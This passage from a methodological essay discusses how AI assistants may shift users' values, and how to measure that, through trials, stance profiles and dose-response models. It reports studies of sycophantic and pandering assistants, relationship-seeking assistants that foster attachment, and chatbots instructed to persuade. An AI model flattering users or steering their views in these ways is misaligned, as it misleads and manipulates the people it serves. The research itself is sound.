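Kirk and colleagues call the sadness measure *separation distress*, and it was one of several signs of attachment. They also looked for attachment in participants' behavior by announcing at the end that the servers would shut down and offering a chance to say goodbye. Overall, 44% of participants said goodbye, but the rate was not significantly higher for relationship-seeking assistants than for relationship-avoiding ones.

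Among the five settings, appeal and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Comparing only 0 with 0.5 would have suggested that warmer assistants are more appealing, and comparing only 0.5 with 1 would have suggested the opposite. Hirsch found similar reversals among television viewers, but extreme viewers might have been unusual people to begin with. Here participants were assigned to the most extreme assistant at random, which rules out that explanation.

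The settings were half a unit apart, so the peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This uncertainty affects predictions about real products, because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28. Making such a model somewhat warmer might increase attachment, but making it much warmer might reduce it.

The effects also changed over time. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking assistants 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm assistants and came to like the cold ones more. Separation distress grew over the same weeks, especially among people with relationship-seeking assistants, even though they felt less understood. A single-session trial would have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth and missed the growing distress.

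Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on psychosocial health. The estimated effect was zero on emotional health and 0.04 standard deviations on social health, and the margins of error exclude effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. But people who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy.

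The results on consciousness are the closest to value drift, though they concern beliefs. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI is conscious, has emotions, is aware of its own existence, feels pain or upset when insulted and feels pleased when thanked. Most participants doubted that AI is conscious, but those with relationship-seeking assistants doubted it less. This effect increased linearly with λ, whereas the assistants' appeal peaked at intermediate values. Researchers therefore can't assume that different outcomes follow the same curve. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the assistant every week, but Kirk and colleagues have reserved those results for a separate paper.

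### Behaviour and number of sessions

The trial randomly varied the assistant's behaviour but gave everyone the same schedule of sessions. To study repeated exposure, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 other people from the same recruitment pool. These participants talked to a randomly assigned version once and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Relationship-seeking raised their belief in AI consciousness by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that this belief shifts only with repeated conversations.

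That is plausible, but the comparison between the two trials is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each one. Researchers didn't randomly assign people to have one session or about twenty, so the two groups could differ in ways that nobody measured. People in the four-week trial also answered the survey right after their last conversation, while people in the single-session trial answered a month after theirs. A single conversation might have shifted their beliefs for a week, and the survey would have missed it. To separate the effect of the number of sessions from the effect of time, researchers would have to randomize people to one, five or twenty sessions, then survey some members of each group immediately and others a month later.

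In Kirk and colleagues' trials, people at λ = 0 still talked to an AI assistant, the ordinary version of Llama without steering. Negative settings made the assistant colder but didn't reduce people's exposure to AI. Any effect that all five versions share cancels out of the comparison, so the trials can measure the effect of changing an assistant's behaviour but not the effect of having an assistant.

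### Assigning ten minutes a day

In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about social and emotional matters, such as stress or a close relationship. Another 60 people continued to use AI as usual. The study ran for five weeks in the summer of 2024.

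Attachment to AI rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the other. Perceived empathy rose by 26 percentage points more in the active group. Dependence on AI and interest in other people's company did not differ significantly between the groups. The study did not measure values.

The attachment result is fragile. Its margin of error runs from 2 to 64 percentage points, and it is one of 20 outcomes in the main comparison. Percentages also make changes on a five-point scale look large, since moving from 1 to 2 is a 100% increase. More seriously, the active group rated its assigned assistant, while the other group rated AI in general. The difference may arise because people find it easier to feel attached to a particular assistant than to AI in general.

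Chandra and colleagues balanced the groups on gender, earlier AI use and mental health conditions. Their paper is less clear about how far assignment was random, so the groups may have differed in other traits. About a quarter of participants also dropped out. If people who disliked confiding in an assistant were more likely to leave the active group, those who remained would look more attached than the full group would have been.

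### Trials of time, content and values

Researchers can also vary the dose by taking AI away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, and its members met more people in person. But 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, which weakens the comparison.

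The reduction in loneliness was larger among people with older accounts, but it did not vary with reported daily use. Months since adoption may therefore measure something about exposure that daily hours do not. However, account age was not randomly assigned, and errors in self-reported hours could have hidden a relationship between daily use and the reduction in loneliness.

Taking AI away from people measures a different effect from giving it to them. If two years of use have changed someone's values, two weeks without an assistant may not change them back. Finding no difference in values after the two weeks would therefore not show that the earlier use had no effect.

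The content of conversations matters even when researchers ask everyone to spend the same amount of time. Shi, Fang and colleagues analysed a further outcome of Fang and colleagues' four-week trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). The share of participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 32% to 43% among those assigned personal topics, and fell from 20% to 19% among those assigned non-personal ones. This supports measuring dose by content as well as by hours. However, the two groups already differed by 11 percentage points at the start, which is more than chance would usually produce. The gap may have arisen because the final sample contained fewer than half of the people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preferences.

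Another trial varied how much the assistant agreed with people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant for three weeks, or to a control group without one. People with the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Intellectual humility, which is closer to a value, did not differ.

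The trial with the best measure of values used a very small dose. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 US adults an established questionnaire on basic values after they had either discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed AI-written text. Compared with reading the text, the conversations shifted priorities toward personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost vanished by the next task. A short conversation can evidently change which values come to mind, but a change that fades this quickly would count as drift only if repetition made it last.

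The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss immoral acts with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments. The changes persisted two weeks later. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, but extreme ratings also tend to move toward the middle by chance. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the sample was small.

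Repeated conversations do not necessarily produce larger changes. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italians discuss the same topic, such as climate change, with a randomly assigned model in four weekly sessions. Their convictions stayed largely stable. Everyone had four sessions, so the study can't show how a fifth session or no sessions would have affected their convictions.

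None of these trials both assigned different numbers of hours or sessions over months and measured basic values. Such a trial would be the most direct check on a gradient found in a survey.

### Checking an observational slope

A trial is most useful as a check when it covers the same people, outcome, period and range of doses as the observational study. Suppose a panel study finds that, over three months, independence scores rise by 0.10 points more for each extra weekly hour of AI use. A trial with a random sample of the panel over the same three months finds that each extra hour adds 0.06 points. The difference of 0.04 points estimates the bias in the observational slope, provided that both slopes are precise enough.

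Equal slopes would be reassuring but not conclusive. Confounding might make the observational slope too steep while errors in reported hours make it too shallow, and the two biases could cancel out. Researchers should therefore correct for errors in the measured dose before they compare the slopes.

The slopes can also differ when both studies are sound. In the earlier example of selection on responsiveness, the observed gradient was 1.0 point per hour. Going from two hours to ten added six points for heavy users and would have added three for light users. If the groups are equally large, a trial that randomly assigned people to two or ten hours would find an average effect of 4.5 points, or about 0.56 per hour. Both figures are correct, but only the trial's is an estimate of what eight more hours would do to people in general.

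The same conversation can affect people differently depending on whether they chose it. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned their partner at random. People generally rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen AI. An observational study includes mostly people who chose to use an assistant, but a trial also assigns it to people who would rather not use it. Researchers can handle this by asking about preferences before random assignment and reporting the effect separately for people who wanted more AI use and people who did not. Results can also differ if the relationship between hours of use and the effect is not linear, because a trial of one to three hours and a survey of users at ten to twenty hours would measure different parts of the curve.

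Researchers might also want to use a short trial to correct a long observational study. Suppose the same panel shows a slope of 1.0 point per weekly hour over four years. The correction depends on how the bias of 0.04 behaves after the first three months:

| Assumption about the bias | Corrected four-year slope |
|---|---|
| It stays at 0.04 points | 0.96 |
| It stays at 40% of the observed slope | 0.60 |
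| It grows by 0.04 points every three months | 0.36 |

Restlessness would fit the last row if it kept adding to people's drift at a steady rate. To learn how the bias develops, researchers could keep the trial running and compare the two slopes again at six months and one year. A gap that doubled to 0.08 by six months would rule out a constant bias, but researchers would need the one-year comparison, and perhaps later ones, to tell whether the bias was growing steadily or in proportion to the observed slope.

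## Matching value change to a particular assistant's stances

A trait such as restlessness can make heavy users change more than light users, but it does not obviously explain why ChatGPT users would move one way on a question and Grok users the other way, whereas influence from the assistants would. If an assistant influences its users, they should move toward the positions it expresses, especially on questions where it differs from other assistants, and they should move further the more they use it.

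Researchers first measure each assistant's *stance profile*, the positions it tends to express across many questions. They then use the profile to predict how the assistant's users will change their answers, and compare the predictions with survey results. Gerbner's coders similarly recorded what television showed before predicting what heavy viewers would believe.

### How the users of two assistants should differ

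Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a 0-to-100 scale, and using an assistant five hours a week for a year moves a person 5% of the way toward the assistant's position. Assistants A and B express different positions on one question and the same position on another.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A's position | 80 | 70 |
| Assistant B's position | 40 | 70 |
| Change among A's users | +1.5 | +1.0 |
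| Change among B's users | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 0 |

On question 1, the two groups end up two points apart. If a news event had also raised everyone's answer by three points, A's users would have moved by 4.5 points and B's by 2.5, and the difference would still be two.

On question 2, AI moved everyone by one point, but this looks like a general trend because both assistants had the same effect. People who used either assistant for ten hours a week would have moved by two points instead of one, so the change still increases with use. But relying on that difference means comparing heavy users with light users again, which brings back the confounding.

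### Measuring a stance profile

The easiest method is to give the assistant a political quiz. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports how seven chatbots answered the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from Pew. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, scored clearly further right on the first quiz than it had in an earlier test, but the second classified it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini refused to answer either quiz.

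Quizzes can also give a different picture from ordinary answers. Arya, an assistant from the conservative social network Gab, was the most conservative model in the Brookings test. The Washington Post later asked six assistants political questions, and according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. (Gab may have changed Arya between the two tests.)

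Since users are influenced by what they read, researchers should measure stances in the kinds of conversation users have. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combines 3,916 writing requests from real chat logs, such as a request for a blog post, with 212 political issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to the 2026 Swedish election. The researchers asked six assistants to write 77 kinds of text about each of 107 policy proposals. A language model scored each text from +2 (only supportive) to −2 (only opposed), and the researchers averaged the scores, leaving out refusals.

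One proposal was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Of Grok's 77 texts, 11 were only supportive, 1 was mostly supportive, 25 were neutral, 17 were mostly opposed, 20 were only opposed and 3 were refusals. Its position was therefore

(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) ÷ 74 = −0.46

The table compares Grok with the other five assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral) on this and three other proposals.

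| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

These scores are more reliable for comparing assistants than for measuring any one assistant's stances. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the language model's scores against human judgements. Some of their "neutral" requests also invited support, such as a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. If this wording pushed every assistant toward agreement by the same amount, the differences between assistants would still be correct.

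Different methods can give different results even for the same company's products. In the Washington Post test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek did so in 70%, while Gemini presented both sides in 93%. In the Swedish study, ChatGPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, people who rated the slant of assistants' answers saw OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, but DeepSeek's as close to neutral on average. The questions, languages and model versions all differed, so researchers should measure each assistant's profile on the same questions they will ask users, in the users' own language.

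Burn-Murdoch's 2026 analysis for the *Financial Times*, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the centre-left. Grok therefore pushed most people to the right but pushed conservative hardliners back toward the centre. This is evidence of how the assistants steer conversations, but a separate survey would be needed to find out whether users' views changed afterwards.

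### The question-by-question model

With a profile for each assistant, researchers can fit one model to everyone's answers. For person i and question j,

change = person effect + question effect + b × Σ dose × (stance − starting view) + error

The sum covers all the assistants the person uses. For each one, the model multiplies the person's dose by the gap between the assistant's stance on question j and the person's starting view. The coefficient b is the share of the gap that each unit of dose closes. In the example, five hours a week closed 5% of the gap, so b was 0.01 per weekly hour.

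The question effect absorbs anything that moves everyone equally on a question, such as the event in the news. The person effect absorbs a person's tendency to move in the same direction on every question. If researchers score all the questions so that higher numbers mean more conservative answers, the person effect will absorb a uniform move to the right, and b will depend on which questions the person moved on most.

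Heavy users may still follow their own trend on a particular question for reasons unrelated to any assistant's stance. Researchers can allow for this by giving each question its own dose effect. The estimate of b then comes only from differences between assistants, so it is less prone to confounding but leaves out any influence the assistants share.

*Regression to the mean*, which may have distorted the Reddit study, is the tendency of unusual scores to be closer to the average when measured again. It can make b positive even when AI has no effect. Suppose the average answer is 50 and half of the variation in answers is temporary. People who score 70 in the first survey will average 60 in the second, and people who score 30 will average 40. If their assistant's stance is 50, both groups will seem to have moved ten points toward it.

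Controlling for the starting view doesn't solve this if people choose assistants they agree with. Suppose A's users usually average 60 and B's usually average 40, and again half of the variation within each group is temporary. If one user of each assistant scores 50 in the first survey, A's user will tend to score 55 next time and B's user 45. Each has only moved back toward their own group's average, but the change looks like movement toward their assistant's position.

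A better solution is to take the starting view from a separate, earlier survey. If researchers calculate the gap from answers in 2021 and the change from answers in 2022 and 2026, an unusually high answer in 2021 won't affect the change, as long as its cause had passed by 2022.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

Researchers should publish the stance profiles, the choice of questions and the measure of dose before they see how users' answers changed. Even if assistants have no influence, users' answers will move toward their assistant's stances on about half the questions, relative to other people's answers, so some questions will always seem to show influence.

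Answers to related questions also tend to change together. Someone who becomes stricter about deportation will probably become stricter about welfare for immigrants, so a hundred questions provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests. Researchers can check a match by swapping the profiles. If Grok's profile predicts the changes among ChatGPT's users as well as ChatGPT's own profile does, the match provides little evidence about either assistant's influence.

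The swap works best with assistants whose stances differ, but most differ only a little. Röttger and colleagues found very similar stances across eight models in late 2024. In the Swedish study, Grok's positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other five assistants, whose own averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.82.

Detecting the effects of small differences between assistants requires large studies. On a scale from 0 to 100, Grok's stance on a third legal gender is 32 points from that of the other five assistants. If users move 5% of the way toward their assistant's stance, Grok's users will move 1.6 points less than the others. With a standard deviation of ten points in individual changes, researchers would need about 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Claude differs from the other assistants by only about six points on the average question,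 so the expected difference is 0.3 points, and detecting it would require about 18,000 people in each group. Combining many questions reduces the number of people needed, but by less than it would if people's answers were unrelated.

Also, only 8% of US adults use Grok, so a survey would need about 7,500 people to include 600 Grok users.

### Whether users move toward an assistant's position

The best evidence that people move toward an assistant's position comes from short experiments on political opinions. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the question-by-question model. The researchers measured models' stances topic by topic, then asked 1,500 people four policy questions each. For each question, they randomly decided whether the person first had to discuss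 it for at least three minutes with a chatbot that had an extreme stance on that topic. People were five percentage points more likely to give the chatbot's answer after talking to it, although two-thirds of their messages only asked for information.

Agreement also rose by 1.2 percentage points with each question people asked the chatbot, but this does not establish a dose-response gradient because the researchers did not randomize the number of questions. They also counted people without a chatbot as having asked zero questions, so the slope would be positive even if the whole effect came from the first question.

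People with a chatbot also spent much longer on each policy question, a median of 225 seconds compared with 16 for people without one. Some of them might have changed their minds after spending that long with any source. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar possibility by randomly assigning 1,147 people in the United Kingdom to research political topics with Claude, GPT-4o, Mistral or an ordinary web search. People's views moved in a progressive direction after the research, by nearly the same amount whether they used AI or search.

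A researcher who studied only the trial's chatbot users, and knew that the chatbots leaned left, might have attributed the whole shift to the chatbots. The shift from research was 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, and the margin of error still allows AI to have added up to 0.16 points more than search. The trial also left out assistants known for a strong political slant, so it can't show what effect Grok would have had.

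GPT-4o did have a small effect of its own in an experiment on history summaries. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike and student protests in 1968, then give their opinions on related issues. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the averages were:

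| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to use a liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to use a conservative framing | 3.36 |

The summaries were factually accurate, so the differences came from framing and emphasis. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said the effect was modest and probably depended on the choice of little-known events. It is still unknown whether such effects accumulate over many uses.

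The experiment also casts doubt on the model's assumption that people move by a fixed share of the gap. If people did, the conservative summaries should have moved liberals the most. Shu and colleagues found strong evidence that these summaries had no effect on liberals, and a clear shift only among readers who were already conservative. The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about the same amount. Researchers could therefore also test versions of the model in which everyone moves equally, or in which people ignore positions too far from their own.

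Effects were larger when researchers deliberately gave chatbots a political side. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants divided a city budget among four services, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by an average of 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

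Another part of this experiment shows that comparing assistants can hide an influence they share. Participants also discussed little-known policies that liberals usually support. The neutral chatbot unexpectedly moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. A researcher who compared only these two chatbots would have found no effect, even though both had shifted participants' views.

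Petrova (2025) points out in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political* that Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects. Nobody in these experiments used an assistant for months, and none of the experiments measured basic values. The experiments make it plausible that an assistant's stances shift people's views, but whether ordinary use produces lasting drift toward a particular assistant's positions remains untested.

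### People choose assistants they agree with

Grok's users may be more conservative than ChatGPT's because conservatives prefer Grok. This difference alone would not produce a false result, because the model compares changes in values. But it can make an effect harder to detect, since people who already agree with their assistant have less room to move toward its views.

Selection is a bigger problem when people with different politics are already moving in different directions. Suppose conservatives are becoming stricter on immigration by two points regardless of AI, and other people aren't changing. If 60% of Grok's users and 30% of ChatGPT's users are conservative, Grok's users will move an average of 0.6 points further toward Grok's position than ChatGPT's users will, even if Grok has no influence on them.

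Comparing people of the same party who use different assistants removes much of this bias. The most useful questions are those on which an assistant departs from its usual politics. Grok was more conservative than the other assistants on migration, crime and gender in Sweden, so a general move to the right among its users could explain a match on all three. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Nemo, a small model, was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. If its users moved left on healthcare and right on gun control, their existing politics would be a much less convincing explanation.

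Researchers can also check whether future Grok users were already moving toward Grok's positions between 2018 and 2022. For the later period, they should classify people by the assistant they used at its start. Otherwise, someone who moves to the right and then switches to Grok will count as a Grok user who moved toward Grok.

Random assignment would solve the selection problem more directly. Researchers could give each participant a free subscription to a randomly chosen assistant, survey them for a year or two, and correct for unused subscriptions as in the encouragement trials described earlier.

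### Use of several assistants

Most of the ChatGPT users who donated their histories used several assistants. For such people, the model adds up the shifts predicted for each assistant. In the example, someone who spends five hours a week with each of A and B should move +1.5 points on question 1 because of A and −0.5 because of B, for a total of +1. Researchers who knew only about A would predict +1.5 and might conclude that A was less influential than it was.

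People who divide their time evenly among assistants also provide little information about which one influenced their values. Researchers will learn more from people who mainly use one assistant, although those people may differ from everyone else.

### Answers adapted to the user

An assistant's stance may depend on who is asking. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of test conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. If an assistant repeats each user's view, the gap between their stances is zero and the model predicts no change in users' views, even if the agreement makes people more extreme.

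In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) measured how much assistants' stances vary between users. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, in which the user revealed a randomly assigned political position and then asked for the assistant's view. The table shows four of the assistants' average answers on abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

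| Assistant | Answer to liberal users | Answer to conservative users | Share of answers without a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.40 | 4.82 | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.21 | 0.09 | 76% |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.05 | 0.07 | 85% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 8.35 | 6.65 | 78% |

Using one stance for everyone can predict change in the wrong direction. When the user revealed nothing, GPT-5.5's average answer was 6.79, or about 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. A liberal who starts at 80 and moves 5% of the way there would change by −0.6 points. But GPT-5.5's answers to liberal users averaged 84, so the predicted change is +0.2. Researchers should therefore measure a separate profile for each kind of user.

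Tailoring does not necessarily remove the differences between assistants. GPT-5.5's answers were more than four points above Grok's for both liberal and conservative users, so researchers could still tell which assistant people had been using by comparing those with the same politics.

However, Grok took a position in only 15% of its answers, so its users would rarely have seen those positions. Counting a refusal as a moderate stance would be misleading, since declining to answer is different from arguing for a compromise. Researchers could instead count only exposure to answers in which the assistant took a position. This may still miss some influence, because DeepSeek and Mistral usually declined to say whether abortion should be legal after they had already replied sympathetically to the user's own statements about it.

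The same problem affects moral judgements, which are closer to values. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models posts in which people described their part in a personal conflict. The models judged each post twice, once as a story about someone else and once as a message from the user. When they addressed the user, they left out between 28% (Claude) and 46% (Llama) of the criticism they had made of the same behaviour in a stranger.

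Measuring stances without a user can also hide differences between assistants. Without a user present, Claude found fault with the person in 94% of the stories and Llama in 87.5%, a gap of less than seven percentage points. The rates at which each model changed its judgement imply that, when addressing the user, Claude still found fault in about 68% of cases and Llama in about 48%, a gap of about 20 points.

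Donated chat histories would show what each user read, but the assistant's answers in them partly reflect the user's own opinions. If researchers used those answers to measure the assistant's stance, they might mistake the user's influence on the assistant for the assistant's influence on the user. It is safer to predict the stance from scripted conversations with similar users, and then check the prediction against the histories.

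### Stances that change with updates

A profile can become outdated within months. Timoneda ran the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2 on the final request for a direct answer. Grok 4.3 averaged 3.9 at the same point. With refusals counted as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a single score for each version would have missed most of the shift.

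Researchers can account for updates by measuring the assistant's profile repeatedly and matching each period of use to the version available at the time. A large change in the profile also allows another test, similar to how other studies use release dates to look for breaks in a trend. Users should start to move toward the new position if the assistant is influencing them. If Grok's liberal users had been moving toward 9.2 and then turned toward 3.9 after the update, their political leanings alone would not easily explain the turn.

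This requires researchers to record stances while each version is still available. Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, and Timoneda could compare the two versions only because he had saved the earlier conversations. Researchers starting a study in 2027 could still ask people which assistants they used in 2024, but to find out what those assistants told them, they would have to rely on tests and chat histories that others had kept.

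## Extrapolating the curve to zero exposure

Comparisons between assistants or between doses cancel out any influence that all users share, so they don't measure how much AI has changed values in total. If nobody has a dose of zero, researchers have to estimate the total by extending the curve below the lowest dose they observed.

Suppose d weekly hours of AI use change a person's independence score by

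effect = 4d ÷ (d + 0.5)

points. The effect rises quickly at first and then levels off just below four points. Other causes add two points for everyone. A survey has equal numbers of people at 2, 5, 10 and 20 hours, and to keep things simple there is no confounding, no selection on responsiveness and no error in the reported hours.

| Weekly hours | 0 (nobody) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
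| True effect of AI | 0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average change in score | 2.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Straight line fitted to users | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

The line has a slope of about 0.03 points per hour, which implies that using AI for ten hours a week raises a person's score by 0.3 points. The true effect is 3.8 points. The line is within 0.2 points of all four averages, but it gives a score of 5.3 at zero hours, where the true score is 2. It is wrong there because more than four-fifths of the effect on ten-hour users comes from their first two hours, and nobody in the survey uses AI for less than two hours a week.

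### Curves that fit the same data

Quite different curves are compatible with these four averages, because they differ mainly below two hours.

| Shape of the curve | Change without AI | Effect of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: every hour adds the same amount | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Threshold: the first two hours do nothing | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Saturating: the first hours do most of the work | 2.0 | 3.8 |
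| Non-monotonic: light use lowers scores, and further use partly restores them | 6.5 | −0.7 |

People might absorb an assistant's outlook in a few conversations, which would give a saturating curve. Use might have no effect until the assistant starts to replace conversations with friends, which would give a threshold. Or a little use might make people wary of relying on a machine until they got used to it, which would give a curve that reverses direction. The shape can also differ between outcomes, as it did in the trial of relationship-seeking assistants.

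A straight line can also make the total effect look too large. Suppose the first two hours have no effect and each additional hour adds 0.4 points. A line fits the users at 2, 5, 10 and 20 hours perfectly, but it implies that ten hours add 4 points when they add 3.2.

Researchers have argued for decades about the effects of low doses of radiation. The clearest evidence that radiation causes cancer comes from people who received fairly high doses, including some survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Most people receive low doses, and no one receives zero, because natural radiation from rocks, soil and space reaches everyone. Safety rules generally rely on the *linear no-threshold model*, which extends a straight line from the higher doses down to zero. Some critics believe that doses below a threshold are harmless, and others believe they are slightly beneficial, a pattern toxicologists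 call *hormesis*. Callaway and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether such reversals at low doses are real effects of radioactivity or come from confounders that matter more at those doses.

More data does not easily settle the dispute. If the effect is proportional to the dose, detecting it at a tenth of the dose takes about 100 times as many people. Regulators can defend the straight line as a precaution, since it assumes that even small doses do some harm. This defence doesn't work for AI, because a straight line fitted to the users in the first example misses most of the effect.

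### Why parallel trends is not enough

De Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated*, examine studies in which nobody is exposed at the first survey and everyone is exposed to some degree at the second. They prove that if the lowest dose is clearly above zero, the parallel trends assumption is compatible with any total effect.

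The proof changes the curve only below the lowest observed dose. It starts with a curve that fits the data and adds three points to the score that everyone would have had without AI. It then bends the curve so that it rejoins the original at the lowest observed dose. The observed scores stay the same, and parallel trends still holds because the three points were the same for everyone. But AI's effect on every user is now three points smaller. The same method works with any other number, positive or negative, even if the curve must be smooth near zero.

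### Testing for near-zero users

The trick fails if people's doses run all the way down to zero, since that leaves no empty stretch in which to bend the curve. *Near-zero users* are people whose dose is positive but close to zero, such as someone who asks a chatbot one question every few months. (Econometricians call them quasi-stayers or a quasi-untreated group.)

To test whether a sample comes from a population with such users, de Chaisemartin and colleagues look only at the two lowest doses:

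T = lowest dose ÷ (second-lowest dose − lowest dose)

If doses continue down to zero, the gap between zero and the lowest dose should be roughly as large as the gap between the lowest dose and the next one. A much larger first gap suggests that doses stop somewhere above zero. The test statistic T is the first gap divided by the second, and the p-value is 1 ÷ (1 + T). At the usual 5% level, researchers reject the hypothesis that near-zero users exist when T is above 19.

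If the two lightest users in a study spend 0.05 and 0.06 hours a week with an assistant, T is 5 and the p-value is 0.17, so the test does not rule out near-zero users. If they spend 2 and 2.05 hours, T is 40 and the p-value is 0.02, so the test does rule them out.

The test is better suited to logs than to questionnaires, because people round their answers. If the two lightest users both report exactly one hour, the denominator is zero and T is infinite. One person who wrongly reports a minute a week could produce the opposite result. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers*, an earlier version of the same paper, squares both doses before calculating T. Squaring keeps the test valid when people become steadily rarer toward zero, but in other cases it makes the test less likely to detect a gap.

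### Near-zero users as a comparison group

If near-zero users exist, researchers can treat them almost like an unexposed group:

average total effect = average change among everyone − average change among near-zero users

Dividing the result by the mean dose gives an effect per hour. The method assumes parallel trends between near-zero users and everyone else, which researchers can check with surveys from before AI assistants spread. It does not assume that people at different doses respond alike, which no earlier survey can check.

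The extrapolation assumes that the effect of AI shrinks to zero as exposure approaches zero. In history B, where any use of AI added four points, near-zero users would have gained all four, and subtracting their change would give an estimated total effect of zero.

Since nobody has exactly zero exposure, de Chaisemartin and colleagues fit a line only to people whose exposure is below a cutoff, called the *bandwidth*, and take the line's value at zero. They give more weight to people closer to zero. A wide bandwidth lets the bend in the curve distort the line, while a narrow one leaves too few people to estimate the line precisely. Their software chooses a bandwidth that balances these two errors and adjusts the margin of error for the remaining distortion.

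Suppose the survey in the first example also included 200 people spread evenly between zero and half an hour a week. An unweighted line fitted to them would give an average estimate of about 2.3 points at zero hours, close to the true value of 2. But if individual changes have a standard deviation of ten points, the margin of error is about 2.8 points. A line fitted to 10,000 people at 2, 5, 10 and 20 hours has a margin of error of only 0.3 points, but its average estimate is 5.3, far from the true value. The 200 light users give the better estimate, though it is too imprecise to be much use on its own.

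To halve the error, researchers need about 5.7 times as many people, compared with four times for an ordinary regression. In a simulation from the earlier version, where the true effect was 1.67, the standard error fell from 1.23 with 100 units to 0.54 with 500.

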